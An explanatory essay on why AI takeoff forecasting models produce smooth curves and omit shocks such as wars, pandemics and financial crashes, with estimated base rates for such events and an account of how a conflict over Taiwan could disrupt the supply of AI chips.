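# Wars, supply disruptions and financial crises as shocks absent from AI takeoff models

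## Why takeoff models produce smooth curves

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from speeding up some work to far exceeding people at nearly all of it. Researchers estimate when it will come and how long it will last using takeoff models, which are sets of equations that project AI capability from computing power, software progress, research labour and investment. The models usually produce a date, or a range of dates, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks at least as well as people.

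These projections rise along smooth curves. They leave out pandemics, a collapse of AI investment, a military attack on a leading AI project, and a war over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Such events do happen, and one could plausibly shift the projected dates by years. How much accuracy a forecast loses by leaving them out depends first on how the models work.

Most takeoff models depend on a quantity called effective compute. Training an AI system takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which developers run on accelerators, chips built for AI training and use. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. Effective compute is the number of training operations multiplied by that gain in efficiency, so if this year's algorithms need half as many operations as last year's, each operation counts double. In *GATE* (2025), Erdil, Potlogea,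 Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI cite studies in which the compute needed for a given benchmark score halved every 9 to 16 months.

More effective compute makes AI more capable. Capable AI earns money, which leads investors to spend more on chips. It also does part of the work of AI research, so better algorithms arrive sooner. Both effects raise effective compute again, and if this feedback loop is strong enough, growth accelerates.

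### The growth equation

Tom Davidson set out the arithmetic in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three things: the quality of the software, the number of operations a dollar buys, and the dollars spent. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

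g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(operations per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

Davidson estimates the combined growth rate at about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a tripling, leaving aside any help from AI in the research itself. He guesses that it takes four orders of magnitude, a ten-thousandfold increase, to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. At that rate, the increase would take eight years. He defines takeoff as this period, which ends about where other writers' takeoffs begin.

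To find the level of effective compute C at time t, one adds up the growth rates since the start:

C(t) = C(0) × exp( ∫₀ᵗ g(s) ds )

Integration smooths its input, so if g changes gradually, C bends gradually. If g falls overnight from 100% a year to 20%, C has a corner but keeps rising. C drops only if the modeller adds a term that suddenly removes compute, and the modeller also has to add any overnight fall in g. The loop doesn't produce such a fall because each growth rate depends on the earlier levels of other variables (spending on the size of the economy, research on the share of tasks that AI can do), and those levels also moved smoothly.

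Davidson's model includes some abrupt changes in growth rate, both up and down. Once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, the world "wakes up" to its value, and growth in the labour and capital going into hardware research rises from about 4% to about 17% a year. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run also climbs, roughly tripling each year until it hits a cap. In Davidson's simpler calculation without AI automation, growth in effective compute falls from about 0.7 to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year once the share reaches that cap. But only the model's own variables can trigger either change, and effective compute keeps rising after the cap.

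Because their inputs are guesses, forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs to produce a distribution of outcomes. Davidson ran his model 10,000 times, and takeoff in the general economy lasted 0.8 years at the 10th percentile, 2.9 years at the median and 12.5 years at the 90th. This wide spread reflects uncertainty about the inputs but doesn't account for shocks during takeoff, because each run draws its inputs at the start and then follows the same equations to the end. A run that draws low investment growth keeps it throughout, and no run has three fast years, then an eighteen-month stop, then a partial recovery.

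Davidson fitted hardware and software progress to historical records, so the resulting trends average over any recessions and shortages in those years. This seems adequate for disruptions of a familiar size. The trends do not account for disruptions missing from the records, and the years of modern AI training include no war between great powers and no long halt in the supply of advanced chips.

### What three models contain

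Davidson's main inputs are the compute that AGI would have needed with 2020 algorithms, the distance between partial and full automation, the growth of human investment, the diminishing returns to hardware and software research, and how much tasks that AI cannot yet do slow progress. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where readers can enter their own values. Davidson's original simulations gave a median date of 2043 for AI able to automate all cognitive tasks. But compute and algorithms have both advanced faster than he expected, and with newer data his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which documents a newer model.

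Davidson acknowledges some of the interruptions he omits. His list of limitations includes lags between developing and deploying AI, and he lengthened his personal estimate of takeoff by about 30% to account for frictions of that kind. He made no adjustment for an unusually large effort to slow down out of caution, such as a delay of more than six months in deployment. The report's summary uses war as evidence for speed. Davidson draws on the wartime expansion of munitions output to judge how fast chip production could grow, and on American defence and space research after the Second World War to judge how fast research budgets could grow.

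GATE joins a model of AI development to a model of the whole economy. Investment buys chips and pays for hardware and software research; the resulting effective compute automates tasks; automation raises output, and part of the output goes back into AI. Its equation for effective compute reads, in words:

change in C = C × (growth rate of software) − δC + (investment × hardware efficiency × software efficiency)

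The equation removes chips only through its middle term. The depreciation rate δ is a constant, for which Erdil and colleagues cite estimates of around 30% a year, covering both physical failure and obsolescence. Chips are therefore lost steadily, and the equation has no term for a sudden loss such as a missile strike on a data centre. In GATE, the cost of adding compute also rises more than proportionally with the speed of expansion, partly because a chip factory takes roughly two years to build, but this friction is permanent too.

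GATE's baseline version cannot represent surprises, because an imaginary planner with perfect foresight chooses all investment to maximise the value of consumption over time. An optional add-on makes the planner uncertain about only one thing, the amount of compute needed to automate a given share of tasks. Users can also cap the size of training runs or tax hardware to imitate regulation. The chapter on limitations discusses data, labour markets, competition between firms and several other gaps at length, but does not mention wars, financial crashes or supply cut-offs. GATE is a tool for comparing economic scenarios, and the omission may do little harm for that purpose, but it does more harm when somebody uses the curve to forecast a date.

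The December 2025 model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, starts instead from the time horizon of AI systems. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. The research organisation METR measures it for coding. The model extrapolates the time horizon to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI that could replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. It then follows the automation of research judgement and, after that, self-improvement up to superintelligence. Its inputs include compute, research labour and the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. In August 2026 the group added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue.

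Of the three models, this one comes closest to allowing for interruptions. The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that growth in the inputs will slow soon, as developers run into limits on chip production, investment, recruitment or energy. These limits are gradual, so including them flattens the curve but leaves it smooth. The forecasters then adjust the output by hand. In December 2025 Eli Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown errors in the model and possible data shortages. In the August 2026 update his colleague Brendan Halstead cut a modelled 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly because of unknown unknowns, which could in principle include a war. But readers cannot tell from this ten-point adjustment how likely he thinks a war is, or how long a delay he thinks it would cause.

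### Forecasts conditional on full speed

In the same update, the AI Futures Project conceded that it had been unclear about whether its dates were for when milestones would actually appear or for when they would appear if only technology held them back. Its supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters had given the matter little thought, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. From August 2026 on, all their forecasts are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, because they think this is more informative than trying to weigh the likelihood of various levels of slowdown.

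That is a good reason, because a single blended date mixes a judgement about technology with one about politics, and a reader who disagrees with one cannot separate it from the other. Other forecasters make similar choices. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* excludes any UK government policy intervention, because its purpose is to help officials develop and test such policies.

The condition clearly excludes government intervention to slow AI down, which is the example the AI Futures Project gives. It is less clear whether it excludes a blockade of Taiwan. A blockade would not forbid an AI company in California from doing anything, but it would reduce the supply of chips, and with fewer chips the fastest technically feasible path is itself slower. The wording could mean either that no blockade happens or that developers go as fast as they can despite one, and the forecast dates under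 these two readings could differ by years.

The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a model may reasonably leave out exogenous shocks, those whose probability does not depend on AI progress, but that forecasters should clearly flag the omission and estimate the probability of such shocks where it is significant. It singles out the AI Futures Project, whose overall forecasts did not mention a conflict. According to the post, the omission matters more now that takeoff is expected in the 2030s, because there is much more time for a war unrelated to AI to come first than when many forecasters expected takeoff in about 2027. The clarification of August 2026 partly addresses the request to flag the omission by stating that the dates assume full speed, but it gives no odds of a shock.

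To turn a conditional forecast into a forecast of what will happen, a reader needs to know how likely the condition is to fail and how the dates would change if it did.

### Describing a shock

A shock is a sudden event, outside the trend, that changes the level or growth of an input to AI progress. A model can describe it well enough by its arrival rate, its size, its duration, and how much of the loss is recovered afterwards. Recovery is easy to overlook. Suppose deliveries of new accelerators stop for a year. If the factories then work double shifts until they clear the backlog, chip supply eventually returns to its old path. If they resume where they left off, supply stays a year behind permanently. If the factories were destroyed, growth restarts from a lower level and the delay is much longer than a year.

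Shocks reach AI progress through four channels, and the models leave unequal room for them.

| Channel | What a shock could do | Where it would enter a takeoff model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Stop deliveries of new accelerators, or destroy working ones | Investment in new compute; the rate at which compute disappears |
| Money | Cut the funds for chips, data centres and research | Growth of spending |
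| People | Take researchers and engineers away from their work | Research labour |
| Political permission | Halt or limit training by government order | Usually nowhere, though GATE's users can cap training runs |

One event can affect AI progress through several channels. A war over Taiwan would affect chip supply first and would probably frighten investors within days. Funding can also fall without a war. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, warns that the surge of investment behind AI is not immune to macroeconomic conditions and that a slowdown could disrupt progress.

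The arrival rate usually takes the form of a hazard rate: the probability per unit of time that an event occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. If the hazard rate h stays constant, the probability of at least one event within T years is

P = 1 − exp(−h × T)

At a hazard rate of 2% a year, a number chosen only for the example, the probability P of at least one such event is 1 − exp(−0.04), or about 4%, over two years and 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%, over ten. A forecaster who expects AGI in two years can leave out such an event with little risk of error, but one who expects it in ten years and leaves the event out has nearly a one-in-five chance of being wrong about conditions over that period.

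The formula can also be used in reverse to derive a hazard rate from published odds. *Taiwan war timelines* quotes the prediction market Manifold at 22% for an invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 and 37% for one before 2030. The chance of no invasion therefore falls from 78% to 63% over 2028 and 2029, which implies a hazard rate of nearly 11% a year. This estimate is only as reliable as the market odds. The post describes 22% as perhaps a bit high, and its author has bet accordingly, but it also says these markets probably don't count blockades and other moves short of a full invasion.

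Given a hazard rate h, a modeller can make events occur at random dates in each simulated run, whereas today's models vary only the slope. Multiplying h by T assumes that the rate is constant. If a shock is endogenous, meaning that its probability rises or falls with AI progress, h changes along the curve, and the modeller has to add it up over time instead.

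## How often great-power wars, pandemics and financial crises occur

The simplest way to estimate a hazard rate is to divide the number of past events by the number of years. If something happened five times in the last century, its rate is 5% a year, and the chance of at least one more in the next ten years is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%. Deciding which events to count is harder. A list of all wars includes many that would have no noticeable effect on any AI company, while the wars most likely to stop AI progress are so rare that there are almost none to count.

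### Wars and their sizes

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, used a standard list of 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. He could not distinguish the timing from a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant rate. The constant-hazard formula also assumes this, so it is defensible for wars in general.

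The sizes of wars are heavy-tailed, meaning that most are small and a few are enormous. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, the probability that a war kills x people is proportional to x^(−1.53), so the probability that it kills at least x is proportional to x^(−0.53). Wars above a given death toll are therefore only about 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that toll. Clauset compares this to a country where heights follow a similar law and the average height is the same as in the United States today. Most people there would be tiny, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. A record spanning decades can easily include none of the very large wars, which matter most.

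Clauset counts a war as large if it is in the deadliest quarter of the list, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 such wars from 1823 to 1939, one every 6.2 years, and only five from 1940 to 2003, one every 12.8 years. The chance of a large war somewhere in the world in any ten years is 80% at the earlier rate and 54% at the later one.

Which rate to use depends on whether war has declined, which is disputed. Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that it has, along with other violence, relying heavily on deaths per head of population. Bear Braumoeller replied in *Only the Dead* (2019) that states go to war about as readily as before. Clauset objects to the per-head measure because world population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, although there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. He also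 simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, and some 62% of them contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. The actual peace would have to last about another century to be statistically significant evidence of change. His test can rule out a dramatic decline but not a modest one, so both rates remain possible for a ten-year forecast.

A war's effect on AI depends more on who is fighting and where than on the number of battle deaths, though. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine passed Clauset's threshold long ago, but AI compute kept growing throughout. A blockade of Taiwan might kill few people and still cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips.

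A great-power war has at least one great power on each side. Six conflicts since 1816 clearly qualify: the Crimean War, the Franco-Austrian War of 1859, the Austro-Prussian War, the Franco-Prussian War and the two world wars. Six in 210 years implies a 2.9% chance of at least one such war per year, or 25% per decade. A looser definition adds the Russo-Japanese War, the Soviet–Japanese fighting of 1939 and the Korean War, raising the chance to 35% per decade. But since 1945 there has been one such war or none, depending on whether China was already a great power when its army fought the Americans in Korea. Wars as deadly as the Second World War are rarer, at about one every 161 years in Clauset's model, or 6% per decade.

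### Pandemics, mild and severe

Mild pandemics are fairly common. According to *Global health 2050*, at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks occurred between the influenza of 1918 and COVID-19, all far less deadly than COVID-19. Six in about a century is 6% a year, or 45% per decade, but none of the six shut offices and borders around the world for months. A forecast that used this rate for disruptions as severe as those of 2020 would greatly exaggerate the risk.

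Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, estimated frequency and severity separately. They used data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, excluding later years because vaccines and effective treatments cut many epidemics short. They measured severity by intensity, defined as deaths per year as a share of world population. A single distribution of intensity fits all the diseases and centuries in the data. It is also heavy-tailed, so epidemics at least ten times as intense are only about five times rarer. The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period, so they let that rate change over time.

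One estimate, based on the frequency of outbreaks from 2000 to 2019, is that an epidemic at least as intense as COVID-19, which was killing about 2.5 million people a year by official counts, should recur every 59 years on average, a 16% chance per decade. But quarantines and lockdowns reduced deaths from COVID-19, and without them it might have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. An epidemic of that underlying strength would be expected only every 209 years, or 5% per decade. It is unclear which figure an AI forecast should use, because governments might also impose lockdowns against a weaker virus. The estimated interval for an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza is 400 years, but it was about 91 years around 1918, when new diseases were emerging more often.

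Later estimates are higher. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, consider the historical record too sparse and too badly reported for estimating rare events, so they simulated a large catalogue of outbreaks, taking into account infection from animals, air travel and armed conflict. They estimate that an event with COVID-19's death toll has an annual probability of 2–3%, or 18–26% per decade. A note from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, reports a 4.2% annual chance, or 35% per decade, of a respiratory pandemic that kills about 10 million people, based on the same line of work. Both estimates exclude deliberate releases and laboratory accidents, so Madhav and colleagues call theirs a lower bound.

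*Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* argues that a widely cited average of 3.3 million outbreak deaths a year is inflated, because the influenza of 1918, which struck before antibiotics existed, raises it almost tenfold. This is a fair criticism of averages, and a forum analysis, *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, likewise attributes 94% of expected epidemic deaths to events that kill at least 0.1% of humanity. But a frequency is less sensitive to one catastrophe, which adds only one to the count however many people it kills. AI forecasters need the frequency of pandemics above some level of disruption. For a repeat of COVID-19, a reasonable working value is 2.5% a year, the middle of Madhav and colleagues' range.

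### Banking crises and stock-market crashes

In a banking crisis, banks fail or need rescuing, and healthy firms struggle to borrow. In a stock-market crash, share prices collapse, and firms can no longer raise money cheaply by selling shares. The two often occur separately. American savings banks failed in large numbers in the late 1980s without a lasting fall in the stock market. After the dot-com boom, the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost about half its value between 2000 and 2002, but no banking crisis followed. In 2007–09, the two occurred together.

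*Systemic Banking Crises Database II* (Laeven and Valencia, 2020) lists 151 systemic banking crises worldwide from 1970 to 2017. A crisis qualifies if the banking system shows serious signs of distress, such as runs and failures, and the government responds with a major intervention. That is about three crises a year, so another one somewhere in the world within ten years is practically certain. It would usually be irrelevant to AI, because most of these crises struck countries that neither finance AI companies nor make their chips. The United States had two, beginning in 1988 and 2007. Two in 48 years is a rate of 4.2% a year, which implies a 34% chance of at least one per decade.

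This rate varies with the credit cycle. Greenwood, Hanson, Shleifer and Sørensen studied postwar crises in 42 countries in *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022). When both credit and asset prices had grown rapidly for three years, a crisis followed within the next three years about 40% of the time, compared with about 7% in normal times. These probabilities correspond to hazard rates of 17% and 2.4% a year. Jordà, Schularick and Taylor used records from 17 countries going back to 1870 in *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), and found that the collapse of an asset boom does more damage when borrowing has fuelled it. A forecaster assessing the risk of a banking crisis should therefore look at who has lent money to AI companies and data-centre builders before using a long-run average.

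A deep fall in share prices is probably the more relevant event for AI, since the companies that buy most of the chips are listed on the stock market or hope to be. The S&P 500 has fallen by roughly half or more three times since 1945: in 1973–74, 2000–02 and 2007–09. Three falls in 80 years imply a 3.75% chance of one in any given year, and a 31% chance of at least one in a decade. Smaller crashes are more common and pass faster. After the crash of October 1987, the index regained its old peak in less than two years, and a slump that short would not delay AI by much.

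### The odds of a war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan has no historical record from which to calculate a frequency. In *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, von Sydow (2024) reviewed a decade of published forecasts and found no open study that set a base rate or used a formal statistical model to estimate the risk. Forecasts therefore rely on human judgement, some of it quite poor. In 2021 a former US national security adviser warned of an invasion within two years, and in 2023 he gave the same two-year warning. An American general had a "gut" feeling that the US would be fighting China in 2025.

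Forecasting platforms at least publish precise questions and the answers to them. The longest-running question cited here is Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022), which a user called casens opened and 886 people had answered by November 2025. A similar Metaculus question about a blockade has only 90 forecasters. Traders bet real money on Polymarket, but its price comes second-hand from *Will China Invade Taiwan?* (2026), published by The Sharp Take, a website about betting odds.

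| Date of forecast | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by 2028 / 2030 / 2035? (Metaculus) | 20% / 30% / 41% |
| October 2025 | The same, by 2028 (casens) | 15% |
| November 2025 | The same, by 2028 (casens) | 10% |
| November 2025 | Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan before 2030 / 2035? (casens) | 40% / 70% |
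| Late April 2026 | Will China invade Taiwan by the end of 2026? (Polymarket, from The Sharp Take) | 7.5% |

The forecast chance of an invasion by 2028 (before 1 January 2028) halved in four months, partly because less time remained. In July, forecasters had given a 5% chance of an invasion before the end of 2025. The forecast for 2026 and 2027 alone still fell, from about 15% to just under 10%. In July 2025, users of the play-money market Manifold also gave a 20% chance on *Will China attempt to invade Taiwan by the end of 2027?*, a question that excludes limited clashes. The Manifold odds of 22% and 37% in *Taiwan war timelines* are above Metaculus's July figures for the same two dates.

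Surveys of experts are harder to turn into probabilities. In 2022 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked 64 China specialists about the next ten years. Von Sydow reports that 52% thought it likely or very likely that China would use force against Taiwan short of an invasion, and 8% thought an invasion likely or very likely. These percentages are shares of experts, not probabilities. In a 2023 survey of about 350 scholars of international relations, the median answer was a 10–19% chance that China would use force against Taiwan within a year.

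The most alarming figure comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' annual survey. In *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025), about 620 American officials and experts surveyed in November 2025 gave an even chance that, during 2026, Chinese pressure on Taiwan "precipitates a severe cross-strait crisis" involving the United States and others in the region. However, respondents could choose only low, moderate or high likelihood, with "moderate" defined as an even chance, and they rated 28 of the 30 contingencies moderate or high. Only about 4% of those invited replied. The previous year's 680 respondents also rated a Taiwan crisis moderate (Taipei Times, 2025), and it has been in the survey's top tier of concern since the 2021 edition (Taipei Times, 2021). The survey is good evidence that experts rank Taiwan near the top of their worries, but it would be a mistake to use 50% as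 the annual probability of a crisis in a model.

News since the platform forecasts has been mixed on the risk of a war over Taiwan. A purge has reduced China's top military body from seven members to two, according to Takshashila Institution's *China’s Taiwan Tryst and The 2027 Question* (2026), which also warns against treating the army's 2027 modernisation target as a date for war. In May 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, some of Trump's advisers reportedly feared a move on Taiwan within five years, according to Kapper's *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?* (2026). The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reports that by October American officials thought an invasion before 2028 unlikely, but the danger could grow after Taiwan's 2028 election if the governing party, which Beijing considers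 separatist, wins again.

Analysts who set out their reasoning disagree just as much. An article from the US Air Force's Air University predicts an invasion of Taiwan within one to three years, because waiting longer would hurt Xi on 11 of the 13 factors it considers. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) expects Xi to hold back in the coming years unless Taiwan crosses one of his red lines, for example by declaring independence. It reasons that when China went to war in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962, its leaders saw an immediate threat.

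A rate of 4% a year for an invasion is a defensible compromise between the November 2025 forecast, which implies about 5% a year for 2026 and 2027, and the July forecast, which implies about 3.4% a year for the early 2030s. The Metaculus figures imply about 13% a year for a blockade. This looks high for an event that has never happened, although the experts in von Sydow's review agree that a blockade is more likely than an invasion.

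### When the count is zero or one

The great-power count since 1945 has a different problem. If the Korean War doesn't qualify, the count is zero, and dividing zero by 80 years gives a rate of zero, which nobody believes. The usual solution is to treat the rate itself as unknown and let the record narrow it down. With a common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, n events in T years give an average rate of (n + ½)/T. The probability of at least one event in the next H years is then

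P = 1 − (T / (T + H))^(n + ½)

With zero great-power wars in 80 years, the estimated average rate is 0.6% a year, and the probability of at least one in the next ten years is 6%. Counting the Korean War raises that probability to 16%, but whether it counts depends on whether China was a great power in 1950. Even if it does, one event is very little evidence, and the 90% range for the ten-year probability is 2% to 39%. The record since 1816 contains more wars and gives a firmer estimate, but most of that period predates nuclear weapons.

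### The chance of at least one shock

The table below is an illustrative calculation using this section's working rates. It leaves out any effect of AI progress on them. To avoid counting a war between the United States and China over Taiwan twice, the second row covers great-power wars elsewhere and uses the lower postwar rate.

| Event | Annual rate | Probability within ten years |
|---|---|---|
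| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 4% | 33% |
| Great-power war elsewhere | 0.6% | 6% |
| Pandemic with at least COVID-19's death toll | 2.5% | 22% |
| American share prices fall by about half | 3.75% | 31% |
| At least one of the four, if independent | 10.85% | 66% |

The last row adds the rates, treating the events as independent, and applies the usual formula to the sum. Over two years instead of ten, the result is 20%. Removing either the invasion or the market crash lowers the ten-year total to about 50%. If the Metaculus forecasters are right about a blockade, the 4% a year in the first row becomes 13%, and the ten-year total rises to 86%.

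The chance of a long delay to AGI is much lower than the 66% chance of a shock, because the four events are all large enough to affect AI progress but would do so to very different degrees. AI development continued through the COVID-19 pandemic, while an invasion of Taiwan could stop deliveries of most advanced chips.

Uncertainty about the rates also makes both decades with no shocks and decades with several shocks more likely. Suppose the combined rate is equally likely to be 5% or 16.7% a year, so that the average is still 10.85%. The chance of at least one shock in ten years falls from 66% to 60%, but the chance of three or more rises from about 10% to about 12%. A Monte Carlo simulation reproduces this effect if it draws the rate once per run and then draws the events, but not if it uses the average rate in every run.

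### Shocks that come together

The table's weakest assumption is that events are independent. Some events cluster because one makes the next more likely. *An extended period of elevated influenza mortality risk follows the main waves* finds that for nearly two decades after an influenza pandemic, there is a high yearly risk of a new outbreak with more than about a third of the main wave's mortality. Banking crises spread between countries that lend to each other, so the many that began in 2007 and 2008 were closer to one event than to many separate ones.

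Other clusters can arise by chance. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, a rate of one every 2.7 years. In Clauset's simulations, where wars don't influence each other, about 11% of histories contain a stretch at least as violent. A few events close together are therefore weak evidence that the underlying rate has risen.

The link that matters most for AI is between an invasion of Taiwan and a collapse in share prices. In every scenario in von Sydow's review, a war over Taiwan does catastrophic damage to the world economy, and share prices would almost certainly fall too. If the two events were independent, the chance of both an invasion and a market collapse within ten years would be about 10%. If every invasion caused a collapse, it would be 33%. The chance of at least one shock is 66% in both cases, since an invasion already counts as one, but shortages of chips and money would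 coincide much more often if invasions caused collapses. The economist Robert Barro avoided the problem of overlapping causes by counting deep falls in output, whatever produced them. A takeoff model has to separate the causes, because chip factories and investors take different lengths of time to replace. It therefore also needs an explicit estimate of how often one shock triggers another.

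## How a war could interrupt the supply of AI chips

A war could slow AI progress most directly by stopping deliveries of new accelerators. How many deliveries stop, and for how long, depends on which parts of the supply chain the fighting reaches. A war over Taiwan would reach the two that are hardest to replace, wafer fabrication and advanced packaging. By contrast, the war in Iran, which began in February 2026 and closed the Strait of Hormuz, only made some of the industry's supplies scarce and expensive.

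### From design to data centre

Nvidia and other American companies design AI accelerators and pay a separate manufacturer to make them. Harit and Budania (2026) explain in *The Global Microchip Conflict* that Taiwan became the centre of advanced chip manufacturing because making chips became far more expensive than designing them.

The manufacturer prints the circuits onto a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, with lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps over about three months in the plant.

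One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge chips at its plants in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). The usual estimates of TSMC's share are somewhat older: around 90% from the Council on Foreign Relations and 92% from Fortune (2023). Both cover the company's whole output, including any from its Arizona plant, so Taiwan's share is slightly lower.

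An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Two of the three main producers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. The third, Micron, is American but has large plants in Taiwan and Japan.

Advanced packaging mounts the processor and the memory on a shared base so that they can exchange data quickly. TSMC does nearly all of this in Taiwan too, with a method called CoWoS. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in October 2026 that TSMC already mass-produces packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print at once, and that he believes no other company can (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026). Intel offers a rival method called EMIB. Wei conceded that competitors are attractive at some costs but said that customers still prefer CoWoS (UDN, *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看*, 2026). Wei has an interest in saying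 so, but Intel would need much more packaging capacity to replace TSMC's.

| Step | Taiwan's part in 2026 | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Small | American companies |
| Advanced lithography machines | Uses them but does not build them | None besides ASML |
| Leading-edge wafers | Nearly all | TSMC in Arizona, Samsung, Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | A minority, through Micron | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron elsewhere |
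| Advanced packaging | Nearly all | Intel and a few smaller suppliers |
| Data centres | Small | Mostly the United States |

The scarcest component limits how many accelerators can be finished. Chips made in Arizona cannot be used until they are packaged, so the Arizona plant protects supply only to the extent that packaging plants outside Taiwan can handle its output.

TSMC is expanding faster in Taiwan than abroad. It has nearly 25 construction projects under way, and over the next few years it plans 13 advanced fabrication and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere. A second Arizona plant should start production in the third quarter of 2027 and a second Japanese one in 2028. TSMC is also considering a site in Texas. A war in 2029 would probably still remove most of the world's capacity, though a somewhat smaller share than a war in 2027.

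### Blockade

In a quarantine, Chinese coast guard ships would inspect or turn back some of the cargo bound for Taiwan and present this as law enforcement. In a blockade, China's armed forces would close the island's ports and airspace. Neither action would physically damage the chip plants. Finished accelerators are light and valuable enough to export by air, so a quarantine of shipping might hardly reduce exports at first, but a blockade would stop them within days.

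A war could also cut off Taiwan's fuel imports. The island gets 30–40% of its electricity from liquefied natural gas, which arrives by ship, and its tanks hold roughly two weeks' supply. TSMC uses about 8% of the island's electricity, so the government could keep TSMC's factories running without gas by cutting off many other users, at least until imported coal ran short as well. The factories also depend on foreign chemicals, gases and spare parts, and a single missing chemical can stop a production line.

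After a shutdown, engineers have to throw away spoiled wafers and recheck their machines, and the first new chips then take another three months. If a blockade ended after a month or two with the plants unharmed, production could plausibly be near normal within half a year.

The blockade might last much longer than that. In late November 2026, nine months into the war in Iran, the US Navy was helping about 32 ships a day through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026). The strait had averaged about 138 crossings a day in 2025. Attackers had struck 17 tankers there since the start of November. The two straits are very different, but the example shows that even a superpower's navy can't necessarily reopen a shipping lane quickly.

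A partial blockade of Taiwan would disrupt imports more than exports, because a few flights can carry very valuable shipments of accelerators, while power stations need regular fuel deliveries by tanker. A blockade could also end in a deal that gives China more access to Taiwanese chips. Production would then recover, but some of the chips would go to different buyers.

### Sanctions without fighting

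Sanctions would probably do the least damage to total output, because they stop trade between particular buyers and sellers while chip plants keep supplying everyone else. American export controls were already forcing out some of TSMC's Chinese customers in 2023, according to Fortune, and TSMC has grown rapidly since.

Sanctions on something the plants need are more dangerous. In *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, Wang (2026) reports that a temporary Chinese export ban and the loss of Qatari supplies in 2026 changed where Asian chipmakers get helium and similar gases. Stocks delay the effect of such a ban on production, and alternative suppliers shorten it. Most materials have several suppliers, but only ASML supplies advanced lithography machines and their spare parts. A government can lift sanctions at any time, and they leave the plants, engineers and machines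 in place.

### Invasion

Chinese troops could capture TSMC's plants undamaged and still be unable to run them. According to IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain*, the plants depend on foreign software, parts and advice, and on engineers who might flee. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, warned that an invasion would make the plants "not operable". He had an interest in discouraging an attack, but the technical argument seems right. The Netherlands is an American ally and would be very unlikely to let ASML, a Dutch company, service the plants' machines under Chinese occupation.

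Chip production in Taiwan would probably stop in the first days of an invasion, when workers stayed home or the power failed. How soon it resumed would depend mostly on who won. If the invasion failed and the engineers survived, production might recover much as it would after a blockade. If China held the island, American buyers could permanently lose access to Taiwanese chips, even if every machine still worked.

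A plant's machines may also be damaged even if its buildings are not. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason examine whether Taiwan could deter an invasion by threatening to destroy its own plants, and conclude that the threat has limited credibility. They also discuss subtle sabotage, which would leave the buildings standing but make them much less useful to an occupier.

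If the fighting destroys the plants, deliveries will stop immediately and won't resume for years. According to *Taiwan war timelines*, one side or the other would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry in a shooting war. Tom's Hardware reports that a researcher at the government bureau for Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has six major plants, suggested that a single missile there would cut world output by 6–10% and halt iPhone production for several years. That seems too much for one missile, because TSMC also makes its most advanced chips in Kaohsiung and is expanding in Tainan, both in southern Taiwan. A longer bombardment could hit all three sites.

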